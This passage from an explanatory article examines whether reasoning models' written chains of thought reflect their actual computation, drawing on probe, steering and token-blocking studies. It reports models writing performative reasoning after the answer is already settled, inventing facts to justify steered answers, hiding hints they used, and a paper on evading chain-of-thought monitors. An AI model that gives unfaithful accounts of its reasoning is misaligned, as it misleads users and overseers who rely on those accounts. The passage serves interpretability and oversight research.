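| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
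| gpt-oss-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Most MMLU questions mainly require recall, and both models often had the answer from the start. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted its final choice with over 90% confidence before the model wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state progressed toward the answer at almost the same rate. For gpt-oss-120B, the gap between the two on GPQA was still about half as large as on MMLU, so its reasoning was partly performative even on hard questions.

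If the answer is settled early, the model can stop reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. The savings depended on the confidence required. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% and also kept 97%.

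Early confidence can be wrong, however, and later steps can correct the error. One MMLU question asked what a line of Python 3 would print. DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured the answer that is right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

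Two other studies changed the early decision to see how the written reasoning would change. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. The probe could sometimes predict this before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the same pattern for answers to questions. Models steered to a wrong answer sometimes invented facts to support it, and sometimes gave true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

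These experiments show that an early internal state can determine both the answer and the argument for it, but they don't show how often this happens without intervention.

### What a probe detects

A probe can also identify a name simply because the model is about to write it, since the activations at that point have to contain whatever is needed to produce the name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether this could be mistaken for a decision. They gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A similar probe for the model's final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing.

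The probe could usually identify the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion and 86% one token before. A researcher who tested only that last position might have concluded that the model had decided much earlier.

Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in one case. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions in thinking mode, a probe applied to all the text so far detected the final answer much more strongly than it detected the next candidate. They can't tell what caused the reversal, because the model, the task and the probe had all changed.

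This second setup is close to Boppana and colleagues', who also used MMLU and a probe that covered the whole text. They got a similar result from forced answers, without a probe. The finding that models often have the answers to easy questions early therefore seems sound. A single probe reading from the middle of a chain is much weaker evidence.

### Where the written steps do the work

The results on GPQA suggest that reasoning is performative mostly on questions the model could have answered at once. Han and colleagues' puzzles give clearer evidence. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% of them right when it had to answer directly, no better than guessing, and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. On a public set of ordering puzzles, written reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 58% to 85%. If a model can't produce an answer without writing out its reasoning, it can't have settled on that answer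 before it started writing.

In some tasks, a model's decision can be detected reliably only late in its chain of thought. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's choice of action at several points in the chain, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Through the first three quarters, the score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end, it rose to 0.976. This late rise is consistent with the model reaching its decision by reasoning, but the paper warns that activations at the end of a chain may simply contain what the model has just written.

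Other evidence doesn't depend on probes. Accuracy on competition problems collapsed when He, Fan and colleagues erased the reasoning of open models. Even GPT-6 Astra had to write out its reasoning to solve long mathematics problems. Boppana and colleagues cite *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues.

However, a hard question doesn't guarantee a faithful chain of thought. In Anthropic's experiments with hints, the models were on average less likely to mention the hint when the question was harder. This is likely because the hint supplied a supposed answer, and a hard question requires written steps only if the model has no such shortcut. Anthropic notes that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning.

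### What happens without "wait"

Expressions of doubt seem like the clearest sign that a model is reconsidering, and Boppana and colleagues found some support for this. They divided DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers to MMLU questions into 215 where the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout and 307 where it was not. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred in 2.0% of the steps in the first group and 4.5% in the second.

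They conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty and occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. Their figures support a weaker claim. The difference is a little over two to one, so many expressions of doubt appear in answers where the probe showed no large shift. The timing is also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift in the probe as at other times, but this wasn't so on GPQA, and in gpt-oss-120B the doubts tended to come before the shifts. Hard questions may produce both more doubt in the text and lower confidence in the probe's readings. So frequent backtracking is some evidence that a question was difficult for the model, but a particular "wait" doesn't mark the moment when the model's answer changed internally.

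Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, made words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" very unlikely in a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, which suggests that the model did not need these words to solve the problems. Without this restriction, its wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as its right ones. Inserting one "wait" into a text that had none also raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions.

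Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a longer list of words in the same model and a larger one. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt:

| Test | 1.5B, normal | 1.5B, words blocked | 7B, normal | 7B, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 28.0% | 28.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
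| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 7.7% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 89.5% |

The models did slightly better on general questions and mostly slightly worse on mathematics. They also kept checking their work using different words, so blocking "wait" doesn't prevent reconsideration. Yu and colleagues describe words like "wait" as surface cues rather than reliable signs of reflection.

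Some of the gains may come from a limit of 4,096 tokens on each response. The smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, which suggests that many responses ended before they reached an answer. If so, anything that shortened the responses would help. The experiment also blocked "I", "we" and "let", so it changed more than expressions of doubt. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a different way to shorten reasoning, warns that suppressing all such words can disrupt reasoning and lower accuracy.

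In models that have learned to use it, "wait" can signal an error in the reasoning. Kou and colleagues gave models the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word of doubt followed within two sentences. In the open model OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made these words a more reliable sign of an error, but also made them more frequent where nothing was wrong. One solution the model wrote after this training included "Wait, 2 is 2/1" among its 36 uses of "wait".

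### Telling a real step from a described one

A step is real in the sense that matters here if the answer depends on it. Fluency, headings and expressions of doubt are poor evidence of this, because a model can learn them from text or copy them from the prompt. Asking the model whether it really took the step doesn't help much either, since Claude's account of carrying the one was itself a reply to such a question. It is more informative to change something and observe the answer:

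| Test | If the answer depends on the step | If the text only describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the step in everything the model wrote before the answer, including hidden reasoning | The working is there | There is only a claim that it happened |
| Stop the model before the step and make it answer | It does worse | It gives the same answer |
| Alter the result of the step and let the model continue | The answer changes, or the model repairs the error | The model carries on as if nothing had changed |
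| Add a hint that points to another answer | The working still leads to the original answer | The working changes to reach the hinted answer |
| Suppress the activations that represent the result | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |

No single test is conclusive. If a model has written the same result in several places, altering one copy has no effect. An early answer that matches the final one shows that the model didn't need the later steps that time, but those steps might have caught a mistake, as they did in the Python question. Suppressing activations requires access to the network and a reliable way to find the right ones.

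Ordinary users can run the first test when a product shows the full chain of thought, and they can try the hint without special access. A summary of the chain is less useful because it may leave out steps or make them seem more orderly than they were. The first test is enough for the advice about the main street. The model wrote nothing before its claim, so it can't have revised a written view, and any weighing in its activations gave no evident basis for reporting five perspectives.
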